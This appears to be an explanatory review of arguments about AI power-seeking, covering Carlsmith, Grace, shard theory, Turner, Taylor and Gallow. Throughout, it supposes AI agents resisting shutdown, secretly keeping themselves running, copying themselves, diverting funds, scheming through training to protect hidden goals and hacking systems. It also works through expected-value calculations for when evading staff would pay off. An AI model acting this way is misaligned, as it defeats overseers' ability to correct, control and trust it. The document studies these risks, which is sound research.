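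He then states instrumental convergence as a claim about these systems. If a system sometimes pursues flawed objectives by planning in ways its designers did not intend, we should expect by default that it will also seek power in unintended ways in some circumstances. His example is an AI that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A. This could do serious harm without being power-seeking. The AI would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or resisted engineers' attempts to take the grid away from it.

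Carlsmith treats this connection as an empirical question. The grid AI might never consider plans that involve gaining power, especially as training would punish any power-seeking that people noticed. But it would know enough to see that power would help town A, and its planning would have to ignore that fact every time, which Carlsmith calls "a delicate dance".

Carlsmith cites OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek experiment as an early sign of instrumental power-seeking. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take blocks and ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them. The experiment shows that training can lead agents to control resources when doing so helps them earn reward. It is weaker evidence about planning because, as Carlsmith notes, it is unclear how much the agents planned, if they did. The researchers also did not try to discourage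 the agents from taking objects.

People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that power attracts most planners, since they plan and have strategic awareness but mostly do not try to take over anything. Carlsmith replies that most people won't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This defends the claim, but makes planners' behaviour depend on how hard the power is to get. He also thinks short-term goals would help limit power-seeking, because they leave less time for schemes to work. However, agents can do more harm in an hour as their abilities grow, and both customers and training on long tasks may push AI towards longer-term goals.

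### Multiplying the six premises

The full argument covers the period up to 2070. Thorstad lists it among the main statements of the case that AI will seek power. Each estimate in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Estimate | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
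| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialised systems without agentic planning may do the work |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than ones that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training may remove most of the tendency, and tests may reveal the rest |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act first |
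| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control after the first large failures |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | A future under AI control might still be a good one |

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%, which matches the figure in the report. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for disasters that do not fit every premise. He held the number loosely. With low and high estimates for the premises it ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

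Readers can also substitute their own figures. Someone who thinks events have already settled the first two premises can drop them, which leaves 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. This assumes the other estimates would stay the same if such systems arrived early, but they might change because society would have had less time to prepare.

Shah estimated the probability of each premise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He reports in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% overall, or about 4% after correcting an underestimate for the fourth premise. Eli Lifland objects in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the method may push estimates down because it involves asking how a catastrophe could come about, rather than how humanity might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares raised a similar worry about requiring a chain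 of things to go wrong when there may be several separate routes to catastrophe.

Carlsmith had anticipated that a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower total, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. He therefore redid the calculation with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. The calculation is more useful for locating disagreements than for settling how large the risk is. For example, doubling the third estimate in the original list, from 40% to 80%, would double the answer, and that estimate depends heavily on what kind of motives training produces.

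### From some incentive to enough incentive

Carlsmith later decided that his 2021 report had left instrumental convergence too vague. An agent may have some reason to seek power but much better reasons not to. In 2024 he set out a framework for when an AI would rationally try to take over the world. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he extended it to "going rogue," his term for seeking or keeping power in harmful, unintended ways. He groups the conditions for going rogue under agency, motivation and incentives.

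There are four conditions on agency. First, the AI must be able to plan. Second, a plan must actually drive its behaviour on the occasion in question. A language model that writes a good business plan on request, for example, may not have chosen its words for their consequences. Third, the AI must stick to the plan long enough to carry it out, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. Fourth, it must consider a plan that involves going rogue. An honest employee may never consider embezzlement, and would reject the idea if she did. But a thief with no conscience might not consider a burglary only because he hasn't noticed that the neighbour's flat is empty. It would be riskier to rely on an AI that resembles the thief, because it would refrain only as long as it kept missing such opportunities.

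The conditions on motivation are less demanding than they sound. The AI must care partly about outcomes in the world, but rules or habits can also motivate it. It must also care about outcomes over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with a ten-minute coding task, for example, may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

Carlsmith thinks that existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions, at least weakly, and that companies are aiming for most of the others. He is less sure about the condition on time horizons. A company might want an AI to help it grow over the next five years, but he sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about an unlimited future. Training could still produce long-term concerns by accident, for example if an AI learned to be harmless and took this to include preventing harm in the distant future.

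To compare the AI's best rogue option with its best alternative, he uses four attitudes and a probability:

- Satisfaction is how much the AI likes the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would have if it succeeded.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.
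- The probability of success, p, is the AI's own estimate.

Carlsmith does not assume that an AI calculates exact expected values, but a simple formula shows how the parts interact. The AI goes rogue if

p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction.

He applies the framework to an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, but would then have to live on the run. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose, on an invented scale, that her ambition is 100, her inhibition 30, her failure aversion 200 and her satisfaction with her job 20. Stealing is worth 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 200 = −65, which is less than the 20 she gets from keeping her job, so she doesn't steal. With the same attitudes, she would steal if her chance of success rose above about 81%.

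### When takeover is easy

The older arguments usually imagine a superintelligent AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead great enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith points out that this assumption greatly simplifies the AI's decision about whether to seek power, because it tends to combine a very high chance of success with a wide choice of routes.

A high chance of success removes failure aversion from the comparison. If the employee were certain to get away with the theft, it would be worth 70 to her, compared with 20 for her job. Certainty would not be enough for a colleague with the same job satisfaction and inhibition who values the money at 25, because the theft would be worth 25 − 30 = −5. The colleague would also need a way to take the money that did not count as lying or stealing by the colleague's own standards. Inhibition would then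 fall to 0, and taking the money would be worth 25, more than the 20 from the job.

An AI with many routes to power might find one that its inhibitions do not cover. An AI with a rule against lying might make a misleading statement that falls outside its internal definition of a lie, and an AI with a rule against killing might build another system without that rule. Carlsmith is not sure this problem is so hard in practice. If developers had good control over an AI's inhibitions, they could block most routes at once with rules against lying, manipulating people, hacking, and doing anything that people would object to at the time.

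If takeover is easy and available by many routes, an AI needs only a slight preference for its results over the best alternative to choose it. This is how Bostrom could imagine an AI taking over the world to make sure that it had made one paperclip. The gain is tiny, but in his example nothing weighs against it. The AI's choice also depends on what it would be taking over. Carlsmith's 2024 version compares a peaceful kingdom with one that a conqueror can win only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. An AI may also have other motives that weigh against takeover, like a person who wants to make a paperclip but would rather spend the week with family than a month on conquest.

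### When success is doubtful

A small risk of failure can outweigh a tiny gain, as with the backup resources in the 100-paperclip example. An AI that is already 99.9% sure it has made its one paperclip does better to stop than to attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of getting the paperclip destroyed. An AI with vast ambitions might accept the same risk. When success is uncertain, whether an AI would seek power depends on how much it wants the power, what it refuses to do, and how it would fare without seeking it, as well as on whether power would be useful to it.

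Carlsmith calls power-seeking "easy" if an attempt is highly likely to succeed and "non-easy" if it has a real chance but not a high one. Developers have more ways to prevent it in the non-easy case. They can shape the AI's motives, such as by strengthening its inhibitions, or shape its options by improving security and making good behaviour more rewarding. Societies do both to prevent theft, teaching children that stealing is wrong and also locking doors. A commenter on the 2024 version added that an AI allowed to sell its labour could lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips, which would make a violent takeover less attractive.

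In his 2024 version, Carlsmith also shares Turner's doubts about counting possible goals. He credits Ben Garfinkel with the point that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that this is a poor reason to expect a particular car not to work. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives well enough for the comparison to hold.

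Which of the two cases people will face is also uncertain. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast. But that AI would probably arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AI systems, including some that had worked on the security around it. Relying on those systems creates another vulnerability, since they might cooperate with the AI they are supposed to restrain, or go rogue separately. Someone who predicts a joint takeover has more to explain, including why all the necessary systems had bad motives and would rather share power with one another than make a deal with humans.

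### The premises and the four properties

The table compares the conditions on an agent with the four properties from the start of this report. Ngo's self-awareness condition belongs with strategic awareness, and his flexibility condition belongs with carrying out the plan.

| Premise | Goal-directedness | Coherence | Cleanness | Goal scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
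| A plan drives the behaviour | Needed on that occasion | Enough to settle on a plan | Not needed | Not needed |
| Strategic awareness, and a search that includes rogue plans | Needed for the search, not for the knowledge | Not needed | Not needed | The agent's knowledge must be broad, but its goal need not be |
| The agent carries out the plan | Needed, to get round obstacles | Needed for as long as the plan takes | Not needed | Not needed |
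| It cares about some outcome | Needed for at least one motive | Not needed across all its motives | Not needed | Power must be able to help with the outcome |
| It cares about a long enough period | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, but the period can be limited |
| Its incentives favour power overall | Needed, so that costs and benefits affect its choice | Enough to weigh the options | Not needed | No fixed minimum, though a wider goal often raises ambition |

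No premise requires a separable goal, and Carlsmith's later work on clean and messy agents discusses why a messy agent can also qualify. Cleanness might still affect the third premise of the 2021 argument, since engineers may find it easier to correct a goal they can locate. Goal-directedness appears in most rows, but more of it does not always mean more power-seeking. A strongly goal-directed agent can fail the last condition if its goal is narrow or if it strongly dislikes breaking rules.

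In the budget example, the explicit maximiser meets the conditions on agency only if its model of the world covers more than servers and prices, because it must foresee what the shutdown would do to its plans. If it can, its time horizon may be long enough, since more than a month of the job remains. Suppose the probability that spending stays below $300,000 is 0.90 if staff take over, 0.96 if the agent secretly keeps itself running, and 0.50 if staff catch it doing so, because of the cost of the clean-up. Hiding is then worth the risk if the chance of escaping detection exceeds about 87%. The agent's only goal is to stay under budget, so it has no inhibitions to weigh against hiding. It would accept the wider access in the fifth week on the same basis. Using that access to freeze other departments' purchases without permission might count as going rogue, but accepting it when an administrator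 offers it does not.

The bounded task-doer can also plan, but it is easier to satisfy. If it regards a 0.90 chance of success as good enough, it can hand over to the staff on Friday, and it needs no access beyond what came with the job. Its limits matter more if the staff are likely to overspend and the chance of success after a handover is only 0.60. Accepting the shutdown then falls short of the task's standard, and the agent's restraint depends on whether it treats the limits on its permissions as limits on how it may do the job.

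The tangle of habits has learned to ask for missing permissions, so it may accept the wider access without any plan to use it. It would then have more power but would not meet Carlsmith's conditions on agency. Its habit of finishing jobs might similarly lead it to schedule work for the week after the shutdown. But practice on thousands of office tasks may also have taught it to make plans. If planning takes over when it reads the administrator's message, it can meet the same conditions as the other two agents without storing the budget as a goal. Whether it then resists depends on how strongly its habit of deferring to administrators counts against the plan, and on whether it sticks to the plan until Friday.

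## Clean and messy goal-directedness, 2022–2026

Carlsmith's premises do not require a separable goal, but people who discuss AI risk often ask what "the goal" of a trained network is and what the same network would do with a different one. These questions may have no good answer for a network that training has shaped through many small corrections. From 2022, several writers asked how the arguments about power-seeking would change if there is no separable goal.

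### Pseudo-agents

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe, starting with its use of "goal-directed". People expect AI to become goal-directed because customers will pay for it, because training may produce it by accident, and because incoherent systems may have reason to correct themselves. Grace argues that these pressures may not favour the kind of goal-directedness that makes most goals dangerous.

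Utility maximisation is the dangerous kind of goal-directedness because maximisers can come into conflict even when their goals look compatible. If one agent wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, a world of red cubes would satisfy both, but the agents will compete for energy once it is scarce.

Grace calls a system that pushes towards an outcome without being a maximiser a "pseudo-agent". Since no physical system can maximise exactly, every real agent is a pseudo-agent to some degree. She places an ordinary thermostat at one end of the range, a thermostat that also controls the windows a little further along, and near the other end a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. She thinks humans may not be very far along this range, but are already enough like maximisers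 to be alarming.

A "weak pseudo-agent" makes some outcome much more likely but is even less like a maximiser than people are. Grace imagines a robot that runs on a huge number of if–then rules, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough rules, it might tidy a house reliably. But it would not look for strange new ways to tidy it, and it would not be under pressure to become more coherent unless some of its rules happened to make it examine and change itself.

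Even a system that does try to correct itself may not get far. Grace gives the example of an agent with these preferences:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers the value of oranges to match pears. Its preferences are now

apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

and they still form a cycle. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but she doubts that a long series of repairs must end in the maximisation of some sensible utility function.

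Commercial pressure also pushes both towards and away from goal-directedness. Customers want to state an objective and leave the system to work out how to achieve it. But if maximisers do damage whenever someone states the objective slightly wrong, customers have reason to buy systems that pursue objectives less thoroughly. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. She expects the market to settle on an intermediate degree of agency, though probably a higher one than would be best for society, because some of the side effects harm people other than the customer.

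Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work answers her points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Carlsmith's version avoids this objection because it requires planning and strategic awareness but not maximisation. The robot with if–then rules is also a poor model of the agents companies now sell, because customers use those agents for tasks that nobody could have written rules for.

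A different possibility in Grace's essay fits them better. She imagines AI systems that forecast markets and make strategic plans for Walmart, but never build nanotechnology to manipulate people's brains, because they are only "behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable". Such a system can plan, but only within a learned pattern of behaviour. Its safety depends on how that pattern extends to situations outside its training.

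### Values as shards

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an account of how such patterns form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes human values as "shards", Pope and Turner's term for context-activated influences on decisions. In the summary's example, a person sees a friend smile and the brain's reward centre responds. The brain then credits and strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship shard" that affects their choices in similar situations.

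LessWrong's *Shard theory* applies the same idea to artificial networks. Reward strengthens whichever computations led to it, making them more likely to activate on similar inputs. This process never explicitly encodes a goal. An agent trained on office tasks might acquire one shard that favours finishing jobs and another that favours asking permission, and its behaviour would depend on which shard the situation activated more strongly.

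Shards can be much more sophisticated than if–then rules. According to LessWrong, some shards in a large network may be intelligent enough that it makes sense to model them as negotiating with one another. This might explain akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement. Someone who resolves in the evening to go running at six may stay in bed the next morning because the warm bed activates different shards.

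Negotiation could also make the agent more coherent over time. Wentworth and Lorell's pizza committee did better once its members agreed in advance on a trade that each would otherwise have vetoed, and shards able to make similar agreements might come to act like a single planner. So even if training first produces many separate influences, a capable agent that reflects on its own behaviour may not stay divided.

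The theory may also exaggerate how local values are to begin with. *Shard theory – is it true for humans?* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. Its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a situation with a reward, but it does not address "top-down" influences that may make values less tied to particular situations. For example, a person who becomes a vegetarian on principle avoids meat even in restaurants they have never visited before.

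### The goal slot and the engine

Carlsmith distinguished between clean and messy agents to question a picture of AI minds that he thought people were taking for granted. In this picture, a "goal slot" contains what the AI wants, and a "goal-pursuing engine" contains its model of the world, its ability to reason about means, and its other skills. Training can change the goal, and the engine then pursues the new one just as competently. Researchers comparing a well-meaning AI with a treacherous one usually imagine the same engine with a different goal.

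Carlsmith considers it a very open question whether trained networks have this structure, and says the distinction is not fully clear to him. Even the cleanest planner consists of small computations that have no goals, so whether a system looks clean may depend on how closely someone examines it.

He borrows the word "sphex-ish", which comes from *Sphex*, a genus of digger wasp known for repeating a fixed routine even after an experimenter has made it pointless. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal but relies on brittle heuristics that stop promoting the goal when circumstances change slightly. A system that is not sphex-ish is strongly goal-directed.

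Carlsmith suspects that humans are somewhere between clean and messy goal-directedness. People can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first attempt after hearing it described, so they must have some general ability to work out how to achieve new goals. But therapists and chief executives rely heavily on gut instinct, and many people follow a rule such as "honesty is the best policy" without calculating when honesty serves their goals. It can be hard to say whether such a rule is a final goal, an instrumental goal, a belief or a skill.

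Different training pressures favour each end of this range. Explicit reasoning about means helps an AI that must cope with many environments and unexpected obstacles, while heuristics help one that must work quickly and with little compute in a narrow range of situations. In Carlsmith's example, a bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat a colleague who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts would fail in the cryptocurrency market. Because every mind has limited resources and experience, he expects AI at around human level, and even somewhat above it, to remain sphex-ish to some extent.

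Companies that sell AI agents want them to handle many kinds of tasks and to work quickly, which suggests they will get agents that mix habit with explicit reasoning. An agent that manages a budget might switch off idle machines by habit, then start to reason explicitly when a supplier changes its prices.

Messiness and brittleness can occur separately, as in people (messy but adaptable) and thermostats (clean but brittle), although Carlsmith treats them as closely related. An AI agent's failure in an unfamiliar situation is therefore evidence about its goal-directedness but does not establish how it stores its goals. Likewise, an agent that handles every obstacle well may still have no goal slot for engineers to find.

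### Bob, Fred and the bricks

Carlsmith illustrates the mixing of values and abilities with two people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted supporter of animal rights who wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred does not care about the animals or the money but loves doing the farm's tasks as efficiently as possible. They are equally intelligent and fit.

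If people had clean goals, Bob could apply his abilities to farm work for as long as the plan required and do it as well as Fred. Carlsmith thinks Fred would probably do better, because Bob would handle the animals less roughly, and horror and disgust would distract him. Bob's compassion is one of his values, but it also affects what he notices and how he moves, so he cannot set it aside at work.

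This matters for scheming, which means behaving well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. If values and abilities mix, a schemer may be more like Bob and perform worse in training than an AI that actually cares about its tasks. People often assume the two would perform about equally well, because both are trying to do the tasks well. Carlsmith does not treat the schemer's possible disadvantage as decisive, because plenty of people do excellent work for ulterior reasons, including spies in governments they despise.

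Messiness also makes it harder for training to turn a harmless model into a schemer. If the model had a clean structure, a small change to its goal slot would be enough, and it would immediately use all its abilities for the new goal. Training might also have to change a messy model's heuristics, tastes and patterns of attention.

#### Protecting a goal through training

A schemer also needs a reason to think its plan will work. Carlsmith examines the usual reason in *Aiming at reward-on-the-episode as part of a power-motivated instrumental strategy*. A model with a goal that concerns the world after its training reasons that earning high reward will keep training from altering that goal, so it can pursue the goal later with more power. In the strongest version of this idea, which Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, the model's goals stop changing altogether once it begins seeking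 reward for this reason, and further training only improves its ability to achieve them.

Carlsmith tests the hypothesis with a thought experiment in which a trillionaire offers an altruist billions of dollars for good causes in return for stacking bricks in the desert for a million years. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, strengthening whatever led to better stacking than expected and weakening whatever led to worse. An altruist with a clean goal slot could accept safely, because they would already be trying hard to stack well and the machine would correct only their technique. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that the altruist would come to love well-stacked bricks and feel revulsion at badly stacked ones.

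Even a clean goal might not survive training. Carlsmith credits Grace with the point that once a model performs well only to gain power later, its ultimate goal no longer affects its performance. Training could then turn a model that secretly wants paperclips into one that secretly wants staples without reducing its reward. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme.

A model may still have reason to scheme if it expects training to change its goal only slightly. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a model values power for its present goal at 100, expects a 50% chance of gaining that power if it schemes, and values its best alternative at 20. If training leaves its goal unchanged, scheming is worth 50. If its later self would achieve only 30% of that value, scheming is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, and the alternative is better. Carlsmith's example of a tolerable change is a paperclip-maximiser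 that training turns into a maximiser of blue paperclips, which would have to use some of its resources on paint.

An altruist already trapped in the desert might still stack bricks well, because a failed escape would lead the machine to change the altruist even more. How much a messy structure weakens the motive for scheming therefore depends on how much the model expects training to change it if it schemes and if it doesn't.

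### Does scheming need a cleaner agent?

Carlsmith sees some reason to think that scheming requires a cleaner, less sphex-ish structure than ordinary helpfulness does. He considers a model trained on human ratings to answer short requests helpfully and honestly. The model needs some flexible reasoning, but it could earn much of its reward through good habits and tastes. A schemer's good behaviour also has to depend on a calculation that behaving well will bring it power. It must be ready to abandon that behaviour when the time comes, because it could never act on its plan if its helpful habits were completely fixed.

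AlphaStar adapts to its opponents in ways that reliably help it win at StarCraft, but it is brittle in other respects. To play well as part of a long-term strategy for gaining power, it would need a model of the world outside the game and far more goal-directedness than winning requires. Carlsmith thinks the same may be true, to a lesser degree, of personal assistance or scientific research.

He also describes a sceptic who refuses to attribute goals to models. This sceptic accepts that a model reliably earns high reward on its training tasks, but does not predict that its behaviour elsewhere will consistently aim at one outcome. On this view, the claim that the model is secretly working towards power adds a lot of unsupported detail about what happens inside it.

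Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, especially where people picture every AI as an expected-utility maximiser. But he points out that schemers are not the only AIs assumed to have goals and reason strategically. Any argument from instrumental convergence assumes this too, as does the expectation that a helpful assistant will keep trying to be helpful in new circumstances. A sceptic who doubts that models will be treacherous because they may lack stable goals therefore has the same reason to doubt that their good intentions are stable.

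The case for a higher standard is strongest for models trained on short requests. It weakens as developers train agents on longer jobs with more setbacks, because those jobs increasingly require the persistence and flexible planning that a schemer would need. A schemer would still differ in behaving well only under certain conditions, which doing a long job honestly does not require.

Carlsmith warns that messy goal-directedness is not reassuring in itself, citing humans as evidence. People plan frauds and coups with the same mixture of habit, impulse and calculation that drives their small indulgences. A general can seize a government without having a single final goal from which everything else follows, as long as a few of his ambitions align for long enough and his officers follow him.

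### Power for its own sake

An agent made of learned tendencies might also seek power without planning to use it. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, set out this argument for intrinsic power-seeking in 2024 in six premises:

1. People will configure AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. This process will reinforce and generalise behaviour that completes tasks reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
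4. The AI will complete these tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce its power-seeking actions again and again.
6. The circuits that training reinforces will probably favour gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not just for the user's benefit.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In the more cautious version that TurnTrout posted on the Alignment Forum, the last premise and the conclusion have only "a decent chance" of being true.

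The first two premises describe what AI companies are trying to do. The third is plausible if power includes money, computing time and access to accounts. The fourth and fifth follow when developers reward results. Most of the uncertainty is in the sixth. Suppose the AI reserves computing time, uses it to finish a job and earns a reward. A tendency to get computing time when a job needs it and a tendency to get it whenever possible would both lead to this action, so the reward doesn't favor one over the other.

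Turner supports the sixth premise with an analogy to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter users and echo their opinions. He hypothesizes that people reward answers they approve of, that they approve of flattery, and that training strengthens the circuits that produce it. This shows how training could create a tendency nobody asked for. But the analogy is imperfect, because reviewers who enjoy flattery reward it directly, while a user who finds an AI keeping money for itself will object. So intrinsic power-seeking is more likely to survive training if it looks like ordinary caution.

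#### From spare capacity to spare copies

Several of Turner's examples of a weak tendency are like this. An AI reserves a little more computing time than it needs, or negotiates so aggressively to raise revenue that it ruins useful relationships. He describes this as a statistical bias, in which no single decision looks like an attempt to gain power. In a more blatant example, an AI earning money online for its user moves some of it into its own Bitcoin wallet.

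A strong tendency would be dangerous. The AI might copy itself to another group of computers in case something happens to the original, and explain in its written reasoning that a small backup will help it serve the user. Turner compares this to motivated reasoning in people. The AI might believe that it shares its overseer's aims, and might in some sense care about humans, while it keeps accumulating resources "just in case". His argument does not require the AI to have a secret long-term goal, although he thinks autonomous systems are reasonably likely to develop long-term goals too.

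Such an AI would be hard to correct by judging its results or its methods. When it gains access to a server it needs for a job, a reviewer sees the same action whether it wants the access for the job or for itself. Turner therefore favours feedback that depends on the network's internal activity, which might differ between the two motives even when the behaviour does not.

#### Prudence or habit?

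Gwern objected that all this is ordinary instrumental prudence. Another commenter on *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* agreed that it still looked instrumental, but suggested Turner might be adding that an agent that has often succeeded by gaining power may become biased towards that strategy and gather too much power. As Gwern's correspondent paraphrased it, Turner's reply was that the circuits are parts of an agent that as a whole has acquired a desire for power, not little agents with plans of their own.

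Both accounts fit a single case of an AI buying spare capacity, but varying the expected cost of failure could distinguish them. Suppose a backup server costs $50 and a failure without one would cost $2,000. If the chance of failure is 5%, the backup saves $100 on average and a prudent agent buys it. If the chance is 1%, it saves only $20, and an agent that knows this and cares only about the user's money should decline. An agent that still buys has a bias towards acquiring resources.

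Turner's own predictions are less precise. He expects agentic systems built within three years, a period that runs into 2027, to be easier for people to steer towards power than towards other goals. He also expects them to seek power in unfamiliar situations without any apparent larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions had already come true and were what one would expect from a flexible agent. If so, they cannot be used to tell which account is right.

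### Dangerous steps in hopeless plans

Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, considers agents that have such tendencies and also plan badly. Carlsmith had already considered AI with only a fair chance of taking over. Taylor argues that a model could successfully carry out dangerous actions even as part of a power-seeking plan that has no plausible chance of working.

The argument combines two features of AI models. First, training can give them tendencies to seek power that do not come from reasoning about means to an end. Taylor says these tendencies can come from reinforcement learning or from "persona selection," in which a model that has learned to imitate many characters comes to act as one of them. Second, their abilities are uneven, so a model may be excellent at small, checkable tasks such as breaking into a computer but poor at judging whether a break-in would advance a broader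 plan.

In Carlsmith's formula, overconfidence can lead an agent to seek power when an accurate estimate of its chances would have deterred it. The employee in his example would steal only if she thought her chance of success was above about 81%. Suppose she is a brilliant hacker but badly overconfident, and thinks she has a 95% chance of getting away with it when the real figure is 5%. She then values theft at 0.95 × 70 − 0.05 × 200 = 56.5, well above the 20 she gets from her job. She will probably end up in prison, but only after breaking into the payment system. An AI whose tendency towards power bypasses such calculations might not consider its chances at all.

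Taylor argues that this creates a period of vulnerability before the risks from rational power-seeking arrive. Completing a harmful step takes less skill than taking and keeping control. The damage is limited because the larger plan fails, but some steps, such as disabling a hospital's computers, can still do serious harm. A clumsy attempt is also easier to notice than a patient one, so it could be a warning if people survive it and respond.

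Taylor recommends that safety work focus more on "option control", which means restricting what a model is able to do. This follows from the diagnosis, because penalising failure or rewarding good behaviour works on an agent that weighs its prospects sensibly, while restrictions also stop one that does not. The same restrictions might help prepare for later models that plan better.

### What messiness prevents

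Messiness makes patient power-seeking the least likely kind, because a patient agent would have to protect one goal throughout training, behave well for months and then act. Suppose that on each day of a plan there is a 5% chance that some other habit or desire takes over and ends it. The agent carries out a one-day plan with probability 0.95 but a thirty-day plan with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21. This assumes that an agent never returns to a plan it has dropped, and people often do. Still, long and secret plans require a consistency that short ones do not, and if Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" thesis is right, more intelligent systems will be less coherent. Messiness also makes the unlimited acquisition that Bostrom described less likely, because an agent acting on a habit has no reason to keep raising the probability of one outcome once the habit is satisfied.

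Plans that fit within a single task are much less affected. An agent that spends an afternoon working around an access restriction needs to keep its goal only until it obtains the password, and its training on difficult tasks will have rewarded that persistence.

Intrinsic power-seeking does not require a separable goal, so messy goal-directedness does not prevent it. If anything, one would expect it in agents driven by a mix of reinforced tendencies. Messiness may also make misguided power-seeking more likely, because an agent whose tendencies bypass its planning has less opportunity to notice that a plan is hopeless.

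Messiness can also weaken the habits that restrain an agent. A clean planner that rejects every plan to interfere with an administrator will do so wherever it recognises the interference. In the messy agent that runs the computing budget, deference to administrators may depend on context too. The agent might defer readily when a message arrives in the usual chat window, but not when the shutdown notice appears as a line in a server log, where its habit of fixing faults is stronger. It could then restart itself without any wish to survive, and engineers would have no single goal to edit.

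## Philosophical objections to instrumental convergence, 2023–2026

An agent with many desires may have some that power would help satisfy and others that give it reason not to seek power. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue survival and resources because these are useful. Since 2023, three philosophers have examined this inference, and they disagree about how far it holds.

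### An agent with random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He asks separately whether having power would be valuable to Sia and whether pursuing it would be rational. He illustrates the difference with his own case. Being a billionaire might help him with his projects, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and because he might fail.

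Some people have answered that a superintelligence could acquire resources at much lower cost. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer already assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. That seems right for costs such as lost time, which matters only to an agent with a better use for the time. The reply seems weaker for the risk of failure, which falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

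He then grants Bostrom two debatable assumptions: that Sia has desires at all, and that people should treat them as a random draw unless someone has designed them carefully. In his model, Sia's desires assign a number to every "world", meaning a complete way that history could go, including what Sia itself does. The draw meets three conditions:

- Nobody has reason to expect Sia to like one world more than another.
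- Each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the rest.

If Sia's desires are chosen at random, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two options with different expected consequences. The difference between the options' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent random numbers, each symmetrically distributed around zero, so the sum is as likely to be positive as negative. For example, Sia is as likely to prefer calculating more digits of pi as to prefer pausing to repurpose the atoms in people's bodies.

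An option has to beat every alternative to be the best one, so no option in a one-off choice can have more than a 50% chance of being Sia's favourite. Gallow also proves that each of n options has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance, which is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four. Bostrom's thesis requires rationality alone to especially favour power, and these results imply that it doesn't, though they would not make Sia safe to build.

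### Three biases that survive

Sia's chances of preferring each option are less even when a choice has more than two options or several stages. Gallow finds that Sia would favour options that leave less to chance. Suppose the utility Sia assigns to each world is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The expected utility of an option that leads to one known world is just that world's utility. If an option could lead to any of four equally likely worlds, its expected utility is the average of their four utilities, which varies only half as much. The certain option is therefore more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. The effect can be modest. In an illustration with three options, the chances of ranking first are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

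Sia would also favour options that leave it more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. If Sia is equally likely to want any of the five most, there is an 80% chance that it prefers one of the later four and turns down the first.

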